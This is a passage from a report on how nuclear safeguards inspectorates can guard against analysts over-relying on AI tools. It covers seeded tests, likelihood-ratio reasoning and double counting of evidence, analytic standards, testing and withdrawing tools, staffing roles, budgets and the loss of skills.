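A general warning about software errors helped with both kinds of error. Warning people specifically about misses did not significantly help them find more. People with the software caught the most misses when they were told that pictures without a T mattered most, apparently because they then searched the pictures without boxes more thoroughly. They still found only 42 per cent of the unmarked Ts, far fewer than people without the software. An inspectorate should therefore give analysts a definite job, such as searching a set of unmarked images, rather than a reminder to be careful. Matzen and colleagues cite a similar result from research on breast scans, where a mild warning about the software had little effect but an instruction to ignore its marks improved performance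 when the marks were wrong.

Seeded tests may keep analysts alert as well as measure what they miss. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for missed rare targets, and only a short burst of searching with many targets and immediate feedback worked. Stein reports that pilots over-rely on automation less after training that includes deliberate failures, and that such training works better than warnings alone. One of Matzen's experiments also suggests that visible errors keep people careful. With 90 per cent accurate software, people caught 89 per cent of false alarms when these made up two-thirds of its errors, but only 50 per cent when they made up one-third. People also found more of the software's misses when false alarms made up the larger share, 44 per cent instead of 26, though this difference could be chance. None of these experiments tested safeguards inspectors. Inspectorates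 that try seeded tests should include items that the software has failed to mark, because analysts who see only seeded alerts will get no practice at finding misses.

Switching between automated and manual work has some experimental support. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had volunteers in a flight simulation temporarily take over a task from the computer. Afterwards the volunteers were better at noticing the computer's failures. Reviewing some footage by hand each week would be the nearest equivalent for inspectors, and would also help them keep their skills. Rotating analysts between different automated tasks has less support. In studies for the British air force in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals missed more of them after about half an hour, which supports short sessions more than it supports any particular rotation.

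Adding a second reviewer may help less than managers expect. Stein cites research in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had missed. People who felt personally accountable made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but following procedures did not give the same protection. A second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first one's answer, and each reviewer should be responsible for a specific judgement.

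### Signs that a supervisor can measure

Supervisors can look for signs of over-reliance in the records that review software already keeps. Each sign may have an innocent cause, so supervisors should treat it as a reason to investigate.

| Sign | What to measure | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get much faster | Typical time per item, and the share closed within a few seconds | Practice or easier items |
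| Corrections vanish | Corrections per 100 drafts, compared with the software's tested error rate | Better software |
| Analysts find nothing by themselves | Items they raise that the software did not mark | Nothing to find |
| Originals stay closed | Share of cited documents that the analyst opened | The analyst knows them already |
| Correct answers become wrong | Changes after seeing the machine's answer, on seeded items | A few very hard items |
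| Seeded misses go unnoticed | Share of unmarked test items found | Harder test items |

Suppose software drafts event lists and seeded tests show that 10 per cent of its entries are wrong. An analyst who corrects only 2 entries in 100 is probably missing about 8 errors. One who changes 25 in 100 is probably making at least 15 unnecessary changes, which is a sign of under-reliance on the software. Supervisors can't judge how inspectors handle alerts in the same way, because when 99 per cent of alerts are false, a careful inspector and a careless one will both dismiss nearly all of them. Supervisors can tell the two apart only by using seeded items.

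Review times help detect unchecked false alarms but are much less useful for misses. The Sandia participants who overlooked an unmarked T had often searched for as long as those who found it. Analysts who know that a supervisor is timing them can also leave an image open while they do something else. The number of seeded misses they find is harder to fake. If an analyst normally finds 15 out of 20, the chance of finding 10 or fewer through bad luck is about 1.4 per cent, so a result that low justifies a closer look.

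Text needs similar tests, and verifiers could copy the format used in *Bias in the Loop*. Its 2,784 participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and decided whether an AI had extracted the values correctly. A safeguards office could plant a few wrong values or unsupported sentences among real summaries and count how many of these errors analysts accept.

Analysts' confidence would be a poor guide to whether they have caught the software's mistakes. In the second experiment by Stites and colleagues, reviewers who wrongly agreed with the software that a classified document was unclassified were more confident than those who correctly disagreed.

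## From a machine alert to a compliance finding

An alert that an analyst has accepted is only a reason to investigate. Before a government or board can make an accusation, the verifier has to confirm the observation, look for an independent source, consider innocent explanations, say how confident it is, ask the state concerned and pass the case to those entitled to judge.

In a hypothetical case, software that compares satellite images flags a building at an industrial site because large cooling units have appeared beside it. The treaty bans undeclared enrichment plants, and the state has declared nothing at the site. Centrifuge plants need cooling, but so do cold stores and data centres.

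The analyst first opens the original images and checks their location and dates. A low sun or a different camera angle can make an unchanged roof look new. Forged images are common enough that the analyst also confirms the file came from the satellite's operator. If the flagged units are missing from a third image, they may have been parked lorries.

These checks can establish that the cooling units exist but not what they cool. The case file should therefore record "cooling units appeared in March" as an observation and "the units cool centrifuges" as a hypothesis. American intelligence agencies must make this distinction under *Analytic Standards* (2015), Intelligence Community Directive 203 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The directive also tells analysts to state any assumption on which a conclusion depends and to explain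 what would follow if the assumption were wrong.

### Weighing a second source

Suppose that one in 100 buildings of this kind hides an enrichment plant, which makes the odds 1 to 99. The software raises an alert on 80 per cent of hidden plants and 8 per cent of innocent buildings, so an alert is ten times as likely if the building hides a plant. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and use it to update the odds:

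new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

After the alert the odds are 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9 per cent. (This is the earlier formula for the share of alerts that are real, written as odds.)

An analyst who hasn't seen the software's mark now examines the images. Analysts working this way judge as suspicious 80 per cent of hidden plants and 16 per cent of innocent buildings, a ratio of 5. If the analyst finds the building suspicious, the odds that it is a hidden plant rise to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for 10,000 buildings.

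| Buildings | Hiding a plant | Innocent | Share hiding a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| With an alert | 80 | 792 | 9% |
| With an alert, and suspicious to an independent analyst | 64 | 127 | 34% |
| With an alert, and suspicious to an analyst who follows the mark | 80 | 792 | 9% |

An analyst who simply follows the mark agrees with every alert, right or wrong. This agreement is equally likely whether or not the building hides a plant, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 9 per cent. If an office multiplied by 5 anyway, it would count the alert twice.

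Most analysts fall somewhere in between. An analyst who follows the mark half the time and judges independently otherwise has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with an alert on a hidden plant and a 58 per cent chance of agreeing with one on an innocent building. The ratio of these chances is about 1.6, so the analyst's agreement raises the probability of a hidden plant only to about 14 per cent.

Hiding the mark from the analyst removes this problem, but the software and the analyst can still make the same errors. For example, most of the software's false alarms might be cold stores, and analysts might find half of all cold stores suspicious. The ratio would again be about 1.6. An office should therefore measure an analyst's ratio on buildings that already have an alert, including seeded ones.

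An independent analyst, unlike one who always follows the machine's mark, can also disagree with it. A verdict of "nothing unusual" would have a likelihood ratio of 20 to 84 and would cut the probability from 9 per cent to about 2.

Double counting is harder to spot when the repeated evidence comes from outside the office. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA investigates suspect sites partly on the basis of voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. Suppose an agency's tip about the building with the cooling units rests on the same software's alert. If the office treats the alert, the analyst who followed it and the tip as three separate sources, each with a ratio of 10, it gets odds of 1,000 to 99 and reports a probability of 91 per cent, when the evidence supports only 9 per cent.

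Machines can also repeat each other's evidence. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model had been shown. Averaging its forecasts with the market's would have counted the market nearly twice.

To guard against this, the analyst can trace each item in the file to its origin and group the items that share one. To check whether two items share an origin, the analyst can ask whether the second would still exist if the first were wrong. If the alert were wrong, a tip based on it would not exist, but a customs record of a shipment of centrifuge parts still would.

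### Innocent explanations

The analyst next lists what else the building could be and looks for evidence that would distinguish between the possibilities. A security fence may be weak evidence, because companies also fence warehouses that store medicines. If fences are as common around innocent buildings of this type as around hidden plants, the fence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate.

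Other evidence can point towards innocence. Suppose radar images show lorries at the loading docks every day, and such traffic occurs at half of innocent buildings but at only one in ten hidden plants. The ratio is 0.2, which cancels the independent analyst's reading and returns the probability to 9 per cent.

However, a state could stage the traffic. If a third of states hiding a plant did this, the ratio would be about 0.67 and the probability would fall only to 25 per cent. Reassuring evidence should therefore carry less weight when it is easy to fake.

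ODNI requires American analysts to assess plausible alternatives, particularly when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. It also asks them to identify indicators, meaning future observations that would change their judgement. In the invented case, a new high-capacity power line would be one. Writing down the indicators in advance makes it harder to treat every later observation as confirmation.

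### Stating likelihood and confidence

Readers interpret words such as "possible" and "likely" differently, so the directive ties a fixed set of terms to percentages. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* records that the director approved the standards in January 2015 and again in June 2023.

| Probability | Term | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Before the alert |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | After the alert, or after an analyst follows it |
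| 20–45% | Unlikely | After an independent reading |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | |
| 55–80% | Likely | |
| 80–95% | Very likely | After counting one alert three times |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | |

Double counting moves the assessment from "very unlikely" to "very likely" without any new evidence. A correct term can also mislead, because a busy official may read "unlikely" as a reason to close the file, though a 34 per cent chance of a secret enrichment plant would justify considerable effort. The assessment should give the number as well as the term.

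Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

The analyst might write: "It is unlikely (about 34 per cent) that the building houses centrifuges. Our confidence is low because the judgement rests on one series of images and on uncertain error rates." The second sentence matters because 34 per cent looks more exact than it is. The probability would be 23 per cent if the analyst's true ratio were 3, and 45 per cent if it were 8.

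The starting odds are still more uncertain. Developers can measure the software's false alarms on innocent buildings, and seeded tests give some idea of its detection rate, but nobody knows what share of industrial buildings hide enrichment plants. An assessment should show how its conclusion changes with the share it assumes.

### Asking the state and referring the case

Asking the state for an explanation can produce evidence that satellites cannot provide. The additional protocol requires the IAEA to give a state the chance to explain an inconsistency before drawing any conclusion about it. The state gets this chance before the IAEA requests access, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Once the test-ban treaty is in force, a state asked by another to clarify an event will have 48 hours to reply.

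Before questioning a state, the verifier should decide what each answer would mean. Suppose that 90 per cent of innocent states would offer a prompt visit, compared with 20 per cent of states hiding a plant. An offer would then lower the probability that the state is hiding a plant from 34 per cent to about 10 per cent, before anyone travelled. A refusal would raise it to about 80 per cent.

But innocent governments also refuse visits, to protect commercial secrets or because they resent the request. If half of them would refuse, a refusal would raise the probability only to about 45 per cent. What a refusal means therefore depends on the country and its earlier conduct, and the judgment of an analyst who knows its politics is a better guide to this than a formula.

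Asking the state about a building reveals that the verifier is watching it. The verifier should therefore order new images before sending the question, so that it can see whether anyone removes equipment afterwards.

If the explanation fails, the case goes to the body with the authority to judge it. A probability does not settle the case, because the legal question often differs from the factual one. For example, the Board's 2025 finding against Iran rested on Iran's failure to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, so the Board didn't have to find that Iran was building a weapon.

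In arms control between states, the parties themselves judge compliance. Panda (2026) points out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that politics has been a greater obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. The test-ban treaty puts an executive council between the accuser and the accused, but only for inspections. A state may base its inspection request on the monitoring network, its own technical intelligence or both. The council must vote within 96 hours, and in that time its members would have to decide whether they trusted another government's evidence, including any software behind it.

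### What a finding must show other states

Governments can reason soundly from the same evidence and still disagree, because they may start from different odds. In the invented case, the alert and the independent reading have a combined likelihood ratio of 50. An ally of the accused state might start from odds of 1 to 999 and arrive at a probability of about 5 per cent, while a rival that starts from 1 to 9 would arrive at about 85 per cent.

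A verifier that publishes only its own figure of 34 per cent makes it easy for both governments to dismiss it. If it publishes the likelihood ratio and its basis, each government can apply its own starting odds, and they can debate the quality of the evidence. The ally could also say what further evidence would change its mind.

ODNI's directive is a useful model for such a file, though it applies only to American agencies and doesn't mention AI. It tells analysts to describe their sources and methods, including the age of the information, the technical details of its collection and the possibility of deception. For a case that began with a machine alert, following it would mean recording at least the following:

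| What the file records | What another state can do with it |
|---|---|
| Data origin: the provider, sensor and time, and everyone who handled the file | Obtain the same image or order a new one |
| Model version and settings, with a sealed copy of the program | Ask for a rerun of the program that raised the alert |
| Known error rates, and the kind of material used to test them | Estimate how much the alert is worth |
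| The analyst's reasons, and whether the analyst saw the mark first | Judge whether the reading is independent |
| Dissent, with the dissenters' reasons | Find the weakest step in the argument |

The version matters because developers keep retraining the software. A dispute may reach a board a year after the alert, and by then the current program might no longer mark the building. Without a sealed copy of the earlier version, nobody could tell whether the evidence or the software had changed.

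Dissent is easily lost as a document moves upwards. In the 2002 American estimate on Iraq, the Energy Department's specialists, who knew the most about centrifuges, doubted that the aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges. Readers of the shorter public version learned only that "some" specialists disagreed. ODNI's later directive requires agencies to tell their readers about significant disagreements. It also gives analysts an ombuds who hears complaints in confidence if their own agency's procedures fail.

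Even a complete file may not satisfy the accused state, which may want to help check the tools. Britain and the United States faced this problem while rehearsing how to verify that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), which maintains America's warheads, describes 15 years of joint work that began in 2000. A 1958 agreement already let the two countries exchange classified nuclear information, so they could test methods on real warheads without a security breach if a method failed.

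The first exercise took place in 2002 at Burghfield, where Britain assembles and takes apart its warheads. During negotiations over access, minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. The agency's main lesson from the whole programme is that monitors must get enough information to confirm a declaration while the host keeps its secrets.

The largest exercise ran from July 2010 to December 2011. The British played Avalonia, which was dismantling a warhead, and the Americans played Tachonia, which was monitoring the dismantlement (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). The two sides negotiated which measuring equipment and seals to use, agreed on detailed procedures and finished with a monitoring visit.

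The monitors and hosts clashed over authentication, the monitors' checks that the equipment was genuine and worked properly. The monitors did not expect to have to justify these checks or their choice of equipment. The hosts expected an equal stake, partly because a mishandled check could lead the monitors to report wrongly that they had failed to verify the dismantlement. The monitors found the hosts' questions "intrusive and controlling" and rebuffed them, which made the hosts doubt the monitors' sincerity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the exercise showed how easily participants can lose their shared confidence in the verification process.

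This role-play was between two close allies and involved measuring equipment rather than AI. But rivals would start with less goodwill, and a host would have more questions about software than about a radiation detector. A state whose building the program has flagged will want to know what data the program was trained on, who tested it and whether it flags similar buildings in friendly countries.

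The parties can settle some of this before any accusation. They could agree which decisions need written reasons and run the software together on images of sites that both sides know to be compliant. The host would see the false alarm rate for itself, but it would also learn something about how to avoid an alert. To limit this, the monitors might let a neutral auditor examine the alert threshold and tell the host only whether it matched the one used in the joint test.

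### Should a machine's overall judgement count?

So far the software has supplied one item of evidence. A verifier could also give a language model the whole file and ask how likely a violation is. The IAEA's 2025 expert workshop opposed letting AI recommend safeguards conclusions, but since then AI systems have become much better at estimating the probability of political events.

Earlier evidence in favour came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which an American intelligence research agency ran in 2019. Over eight months, participants answered 398 questions on subjects including elections, battle deaths and oil prices. One team's system combined forecasts from people and statistical models. On questions with suitable historical data, it gave a model the weight of eight average forecasters.

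The competition used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The combined system scored 0.307, about 10 per cent better than the 0.340 scored by the best method using only people. The best model and the people who hadn't seen any machine forecasts also tended to do well on different questions (the correlation was only 0.3), which is when combining sources helps most.

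In the team's own breakdown, about 97 per cent of the advantage came from having more human forecasts and a better way of combining them. Some of those forecasters had seen the machine models' predictions, so the breakdown may understate the models' contribution. Access to the predictions helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. The clearest benefit came when few people had answered a question, because the models then kept the combined forecast from getting much worse. Verifiers with too few analysts might value this most.

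Language models have since gone much further. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup is a public forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Its questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how far an outbreak of hantavirus would spread. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest lasted only four months.

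*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Professionals still took the first four places in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, so a verifier would gain little by polling every available model.

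The comparison with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in such contests, is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from them in July 2026, but relied on human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objects that those people worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas its own forecasters work in teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, a year after arguing that they couldn't compete.

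These results make it hard to justify ignoring a machine's estimate altogether. ODNI's standards call for analysis based on all relevant information. If a system has forecast hundreds of political events as accurately as professionals, an office that refuses to look at its estimate may be protecting its analysts' status more than the quality of the finding.

Organisers of forecasting contests can score each forecast because they learn the outcome, such as the price of oil, by the end of the season. Verifiers seldom learn the outcome, so they cannot build up the same kind of record. Human analysts lack such a record too, since nobody has scored them on hundreds of hidden enrichment plants. The lack of a record is a reason to doubt any overall probability, but it doesn't show that the analysts' probabilities are better.

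Verifiers can get some evidence by scoring both on narrower questions whose answers will become known, such as whether a state will admit inspectors by March or whether a visit will find a cold store. Past cases are less useful because a language model may have learned in training how the Iraqi and Libyan cases ended, even if developers hide later information from the forecasting system when they rerun it on old questions. And a model that predicts the results of visits to ordinary buildings well might do worse when a state is working hard to deceive it.

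An accused state also needs evidence it can respond to. It can challenge a photograph by opening the building to inspectors, or a customs record by producing the goods, but it has no obvious way to challenge a model's estimate that a violation is 80 per cent likely. Modern systems can write out their reasoning, but this helps only where each step cites evidence that others can check.

Someone must also be accountable for mistakes. An official who signs a finding can explain it to a parliament or lose a job over it, but a government that relied on a model could blame the developer, who could blame the data. Requiring an official's signature solves this only if that official has the time and authority to reject the model's result. An official who overrules a well-tested estimate should also have to record why.

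Access to the tools is unequal, though perhaps less so than it seems. The winner of the Metaculus Cup spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, so a small foreign ministry could afford to build one. But these systems run on models from a handful of companies, and some developers add data that others cannot easily get. A government that must check an accusation with a model from the accuser's country has little reason to trust the result. The supplier could also withdraw access during a crisis.

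On balance, analysts should treat a model's overall judgement as a second opinion on the file, not as further evidence. A model that has been given the alert, the analyst's notes and the tip has no independent evidence, so multiplying the odds by its estimate would count all three again. The office should get the estimate without showing the model the analysts' conclusion, and the analysts should record that conclusion before they see the estimate. If their figure is 34 per cent and the model's is 80, they can find out which item the model weighted differently and whether that weighting was justified.

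The Board or government that judges the case could then see both figures, along with the machine's record on questions whose answers are now known. Any state on the Board should be able to run the same model version on the same file. But part of the file will usually be secret, and a state that runs the model on only the unclassified part may get a different answer without knowing why.

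## Testing, staffing and auditing the combined system

A state can rerun the program behind an accusation and trust its error rates only if someone has kept the version used and measured those rates. This work takes up some of the time the software saves, so an office that buys a tool without setting aside hours for testing will probably have no time to test it.

### Before the tool arrives

The office should start by measuring its existing procedure. Seeded tests show what share of events the analysts find, and timesheets show how long they take. Without this baseline, managers may compare the tool with perfect detection instead of the analysts' actual performance.

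Offices should record hours per item rather than per year, because the number of items varies. Oak Ridge National Laboratory counted 1,768 satellite images that the IAEA acquired in 2023, and Xinhua's figure for 2025 is about 60 per cent higher. A change in an office's total hours between those two years would reflect the increase in images more than any effect of its software.

The next step is to choose a task narrow enough to test, such as "mark each time a cask leaves the pool hall" rather than "review the surveillance footage." To check quickly whether the task is specific enough, the office can give the same 100 items to two analysts working separately. If they disagree on 20, the office has to settle what it is looking for before it can score a program.

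The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists improvements for which the Department of Safeguards wants outside support. Managers ranked them by effectiveness, efficiency, effort compared with benefit, the size of the problem, and urgency. An office choosing its first tool should also ask whether anyone can test the result. One use of AI suggested at the IAEA's 2025 workshop, finding faulty cameras, would be easy to test because a technician who inspects the camera soon finds out whether the program was right.

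The test set should come from the office's own data. The workshop advised the IAEA to develop internal benchmarks for satellite images to see how models perform under safeguards conditions. An independent tester should include night scenes, snow, covered loads and at least one site that the developers did not use for training. Two people label each item separately, and a third settles differences. To show 95 per cent detection in each of six conditions, with 59 events for each, the office needs 354 events.

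Analysts produce some training labels in their normal work, with little extra effort. Oak Ridge describes the IAEA's Open-Source Information System, which continuously collects material from the web for analysts to review, tag and annotate. Developers can train a program on those tags, and the IAEA has built a prototype that predicts which new documents are relevant. However, the tags cover only what the system collected, so a program trained on them cannot learn to find the kinds of documents the collection misses.

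### Running the old and new procedures together

Oak Ridge's researchers recommend running AI alongside expert analysis during validation. The old procedure still provides the official result. A second group of analysts works with the AI tool, because the tool's score doesn't measure how analysts respond to its alerts.

In an invented trial, both groups review footage containing the same 100 seeded events.

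| | Found with the tool | Missed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the old procedure | 80 | 5 |
| Missed by the old procedure | 12 | 3 |

The old procedure finds 85 events and the new one 92, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from one point worse to 15 points better. The office can say that the new procedure is not much worse, but not yet that it is better. It should also look closely at the five events that only the old procedure found. If all five happened at night, the new procedure has a serious fault that can't be seen in the overall average.

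The manager should write the acceptance criteria before anyone opens these results, since it is easy to find reasons to accept a tool that the office has already paid for. The criteria should apply to the combined system. For example, the manager might require that:

- detection is no more than 5 points worse than before, even at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval;
- detection meets a minimum in each condition, including darkness and covered loads;
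- analysts can check a normal week's alerts within that week;
- total review time falls by at least a third.

The trial above meets the first criterion. If the tool then fails on covered loads, the time it saves elsewhere should not rescue it.

### Introducing, watching and withdrawing the tool

An accepted tool should still start at one site, where it can add items to the analysts' list but not remove any. If that goes well, the office can extend it to several sites and use it to set the order of review. The office should let it remove items only at a later stage. A surveillance tool may not need the eight years of parallel running that NET-VISA had, but the trial should cover at least one refuelling and both summer and winter light.

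The system's performance can decline even when its software stays the same, because an operator may buy a new type of cask, a satellite company may replace a sensor, or a state may alter its routine. To detect a decline, the tester could plant 20 test events a month. If the system normally finds 95 per cent of them, it will miss four or more in fewer than 2 per cent of months, so four misses in a month are a good reason to investigate.

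This check would catch a large decline fairly quickly. If detection fell to 80 per cent, there would be a 59 per cent chance of four or more misses in the first month, and an 83 per cent chance of that many in at least one of the first two months. A fall to 90 per cent would trigger the check in only 13 per cent of months, so the tester should also add up the results over the year. Out of 240 events, the system would be expected to miss about 12 at 95 per cent detection and 24 at 90 per cent.

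The tool owner may be able to correct the decline by retraining the tool, but the retrained version needs testing as if it were new. The old test set also loses value each time developers see which items the tool got wrong, because they can adjust the next version to fit those items. The tester should keep part of the set sealed and replace some of it every year.

If retraining fails, the office has to withdraw the tool. It should decide beforehand what result would require withdrawal and who can order it. After withdrawing the tool, the office must recheck everything the tool has filtered since its last successful test, because nobody knows when its performance began to decline. Checking a random sample of discarded images is not thorough enough to replace this review. The office therefore needs to keep the original footage and a working copy of the old procedure.

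### Who does each job

This work needs four roles, and each of them gives its holder a different reason to be lenient.

| Role | Main jobs |
|---|---|
| Analyst | Labels examples, checks alerts, records reasons and reports errors |
| Tool owner | Maintains the software, its versions and its access to data |
| Independent tester | Builds the sealed test set, plants seeded events and reports the results |
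| Manager who accepts the risk | Sets the criteria, approves each stage in writing and can stop the tool |

A tool owner who also runs the tests will know which items the program handles poorly and may leave them out of the tests, even without meaning to. An analyst who runs the tests will know which events are planted. An analyst who owns the tool can raise the alert threshold in a busy week and reduce everyone's workload, including their own.

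A manager who championed the tool and also runs it will be slow to withdraw it. If the same manager tests it too, they can relax a pass criterion after seeing the result, and nobody else will have the figures needed to object.

American aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. After two crashes killed 346 people, a congressional inquiry reported in 2020 that the arrangement had created conflicts of interest.

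Developers and users can still work closely together. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues' paper on the Next Generation Model Trainer has co-authors from the European Commission's research centre, which developed the tool, and from both inspectorates that tried it. Their cooperation probably made the tool more practical, though it doesn't replace a test by an outsider.

A small office may not have four people to spare. If it has to combine two jobs, analyst and tool owner are probably the least harmful pair, provided the threshold can't change without the manager's approval. The office should borrow a tester from elsewhere rather than combine that job with any other.

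### A budget for one tool

The following annual budget is invented. It counts staff hours for a tool that saves analysts 2,000 hours of review.

| Hours | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Review time saved | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Labelling | 600 | 200 |
| Testing | 300 | 300 |
| Training | 200 | 200 |
| Audits | 250 | 250 |
| Overhead | 300 | 300 |
| Total cost | 1,650 | 1,250 |
| Net gain | 350 | 750 |

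In the first year, the office keeps less than a fifth of the 2,000 hours the tool is expected to save. If the tool saved only 1,650 hours, there would be no net gain. An estimate based on a supplier's demonstration could easily be wrong by those 350 hours.

All five costs recur. Labelling costs fall after the first year because most of the examples remain useful, but they rise again when the office adds a plant or replaces its cameras. Testing recurs with each new version and each month's seeded events. Training continues because staff leave and the software changes. Audits continue for as long as the office uses the tool, because they check whether people follow the procedure and whether the records are complete. Overhead covers meetings, security updates and keeping old versions.

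Testing and audits are the easiest work to cut, because stopping them has no visible effect. Without them, the manager could report a first-year saving of 900 hours instead of 350, but the office would not know what it had missed.

A tool failure can also take up many staff hours. Suppose the tester discovers in the second year that the tool has been unreliable for three months. Reviewing the footage from those months again takes 500 hours. If the office then works without the tool for another three months, it loses 500 hours of expected savings. Together, these turn the year's gain of 750 hours into a loss of 250.

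The hours are also not interchangeable, because the people who label difficult images are usually the experienced analysts whose time the office most wanted to save. The table leaves out the purchase price, computers and the work of developing the tool. If development took 1,500 staff hours, the office would recover them only in the third year, assuming that year went as well as the second.

A tool that saves no time can still be worth having if it helps analysts find more. In that case the manager should justify it by its detection rate and budget for the extra hours.

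### What the agencies have published

Public documents are of little help with such a budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* gives the IAEA's total regular budget as €442.1 million, but this covers the whole agency. The Department of Safeguards' 2026 list of priorities specifies the kinds of support the department wants but does not give a cost for each capability.

The IAEA funds inspections from its regular budget but depends heavily on voluntary contributions to develop new capabilities. These come mainly through 24 support programmes, 23 of them run by individual countries and one by the European Commission. The programmes provide money, equipment, access to facilities and experts who cost the IAEA nothing.

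Voluntary funding suits the first year of the invented budget better than the later ones. A donor can pay for 600 hours of labelling and see a finished tool, but someone must then supply 1,250 hours of work every year. The IAEA recognises the general problem and wants donors to commit to sustained funding for areas such as training and laboratories. It is also exploring a fund that could take contributions from private companies.

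Donated expertise also raises a question of independence. China, Russia and the United States all have support programmes, and one of them might reasonably distrust a tool that specialists from another had trained. The IAEA could reduce this concern by choosing a tester from a different country and letting other states see the test method. It would need similar care with a company that donated software and hoped to sell more.

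The department's AI initiative, SGAi, is meant to find uses for AI, put them into operation and write rules for responsible use. A companion project, SGLake, will bring data from separate systems onto one secure platform. This is sensible because a program can't compare an inspection report with a satellite image stored in a system that doesn't connect to it. In October 2025 the IAEA also told the United Nations that it had issued guidelines on generative AI.

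Confidentiality adds to the cost. The department wants clear rules on which staff can see which data, and software that can process foreign-language material inside its air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside systems. Such an office can't send its files to a commercial model over the internet. It has to run a model on its own computers, install updates by hand and use cleared staff for labelling. The Joint Research Centre describes similar restrictions on the data for its surveillance tool. But a model on an isolated network doesn't change until the office changes it, so test results stay valid for longer.

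Oak Ridge explains that a language model can draw on a searchable database of source documents, which staff can update without retraining the model. The workshop preferred this approach for adding specialist knowledge because retraining takes more resources and must be repeated regularly. But the tester still has to check the search after a large update, since new documents can push an important old one down the ranking.

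Intelligence agencies publish less about their spending, but in September 2024 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, announced a data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million. Although its needs are far larger than a safeguards office's, the contract shows that labelling can be a major expense even for an agency with thousands of analysts.

Most of these plans include staff training. AI literacy is among the 17 capabilities for which the IAEA most needs outside support. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NNSA Eyes Human-Machine Teaming to Boost Mission Efficiency*, Kayla Gunter, an official at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, says that her agency can deploy the technology but also has to build the skills to use it. Grossi told an IAEA symposium on AI and nuclear energy in December 2025 that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is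 right", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*. Staff can do this checking only if their office trains them to detect errors and gives them enough time.

The November 2026 safeguards symposium brought about 1,000 people to Vienna. Aparo told them that changes in the operating environment were "testing our resilience", Xinhua reported. He also highlighted progress, including better equipment for inspectors and the first full cycle of COMPASS, a programme that helps states build their own safeguards capacity. The IAEA said it would give participants the accepted abstracts unedited, so an error rate in one is best treated as the developer's own figure until someone else repeats the test.

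### Keeping the ability to work without the tool

An office can safely withdraw a failed tool only if its analysts can still do the work. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues suggests that this ability may decline after AI is introduced. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found growths in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

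That is a fall of about a fifth within months. The study didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. The result is still a warning for verifiers, because these doctors had years of experience and continued to do some examinations without help.

Some piloting skills last better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, an analyst might still recognise casks but lose the habit of working out where each one should have gone.

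Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann concluded this in 2016 after 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, generally flew less precisely than short-haul pilots.

A case from accounting is closer to an analyst's desk work. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a firm that stopped using software for managing fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Staff then discovered that they no longer understood parts of the work well enough to do them, a problem the firm had not noticed while the software was running. The researchers relied on interviews rather than skill tests, so they couldn't tell how much ability the staff had lost.

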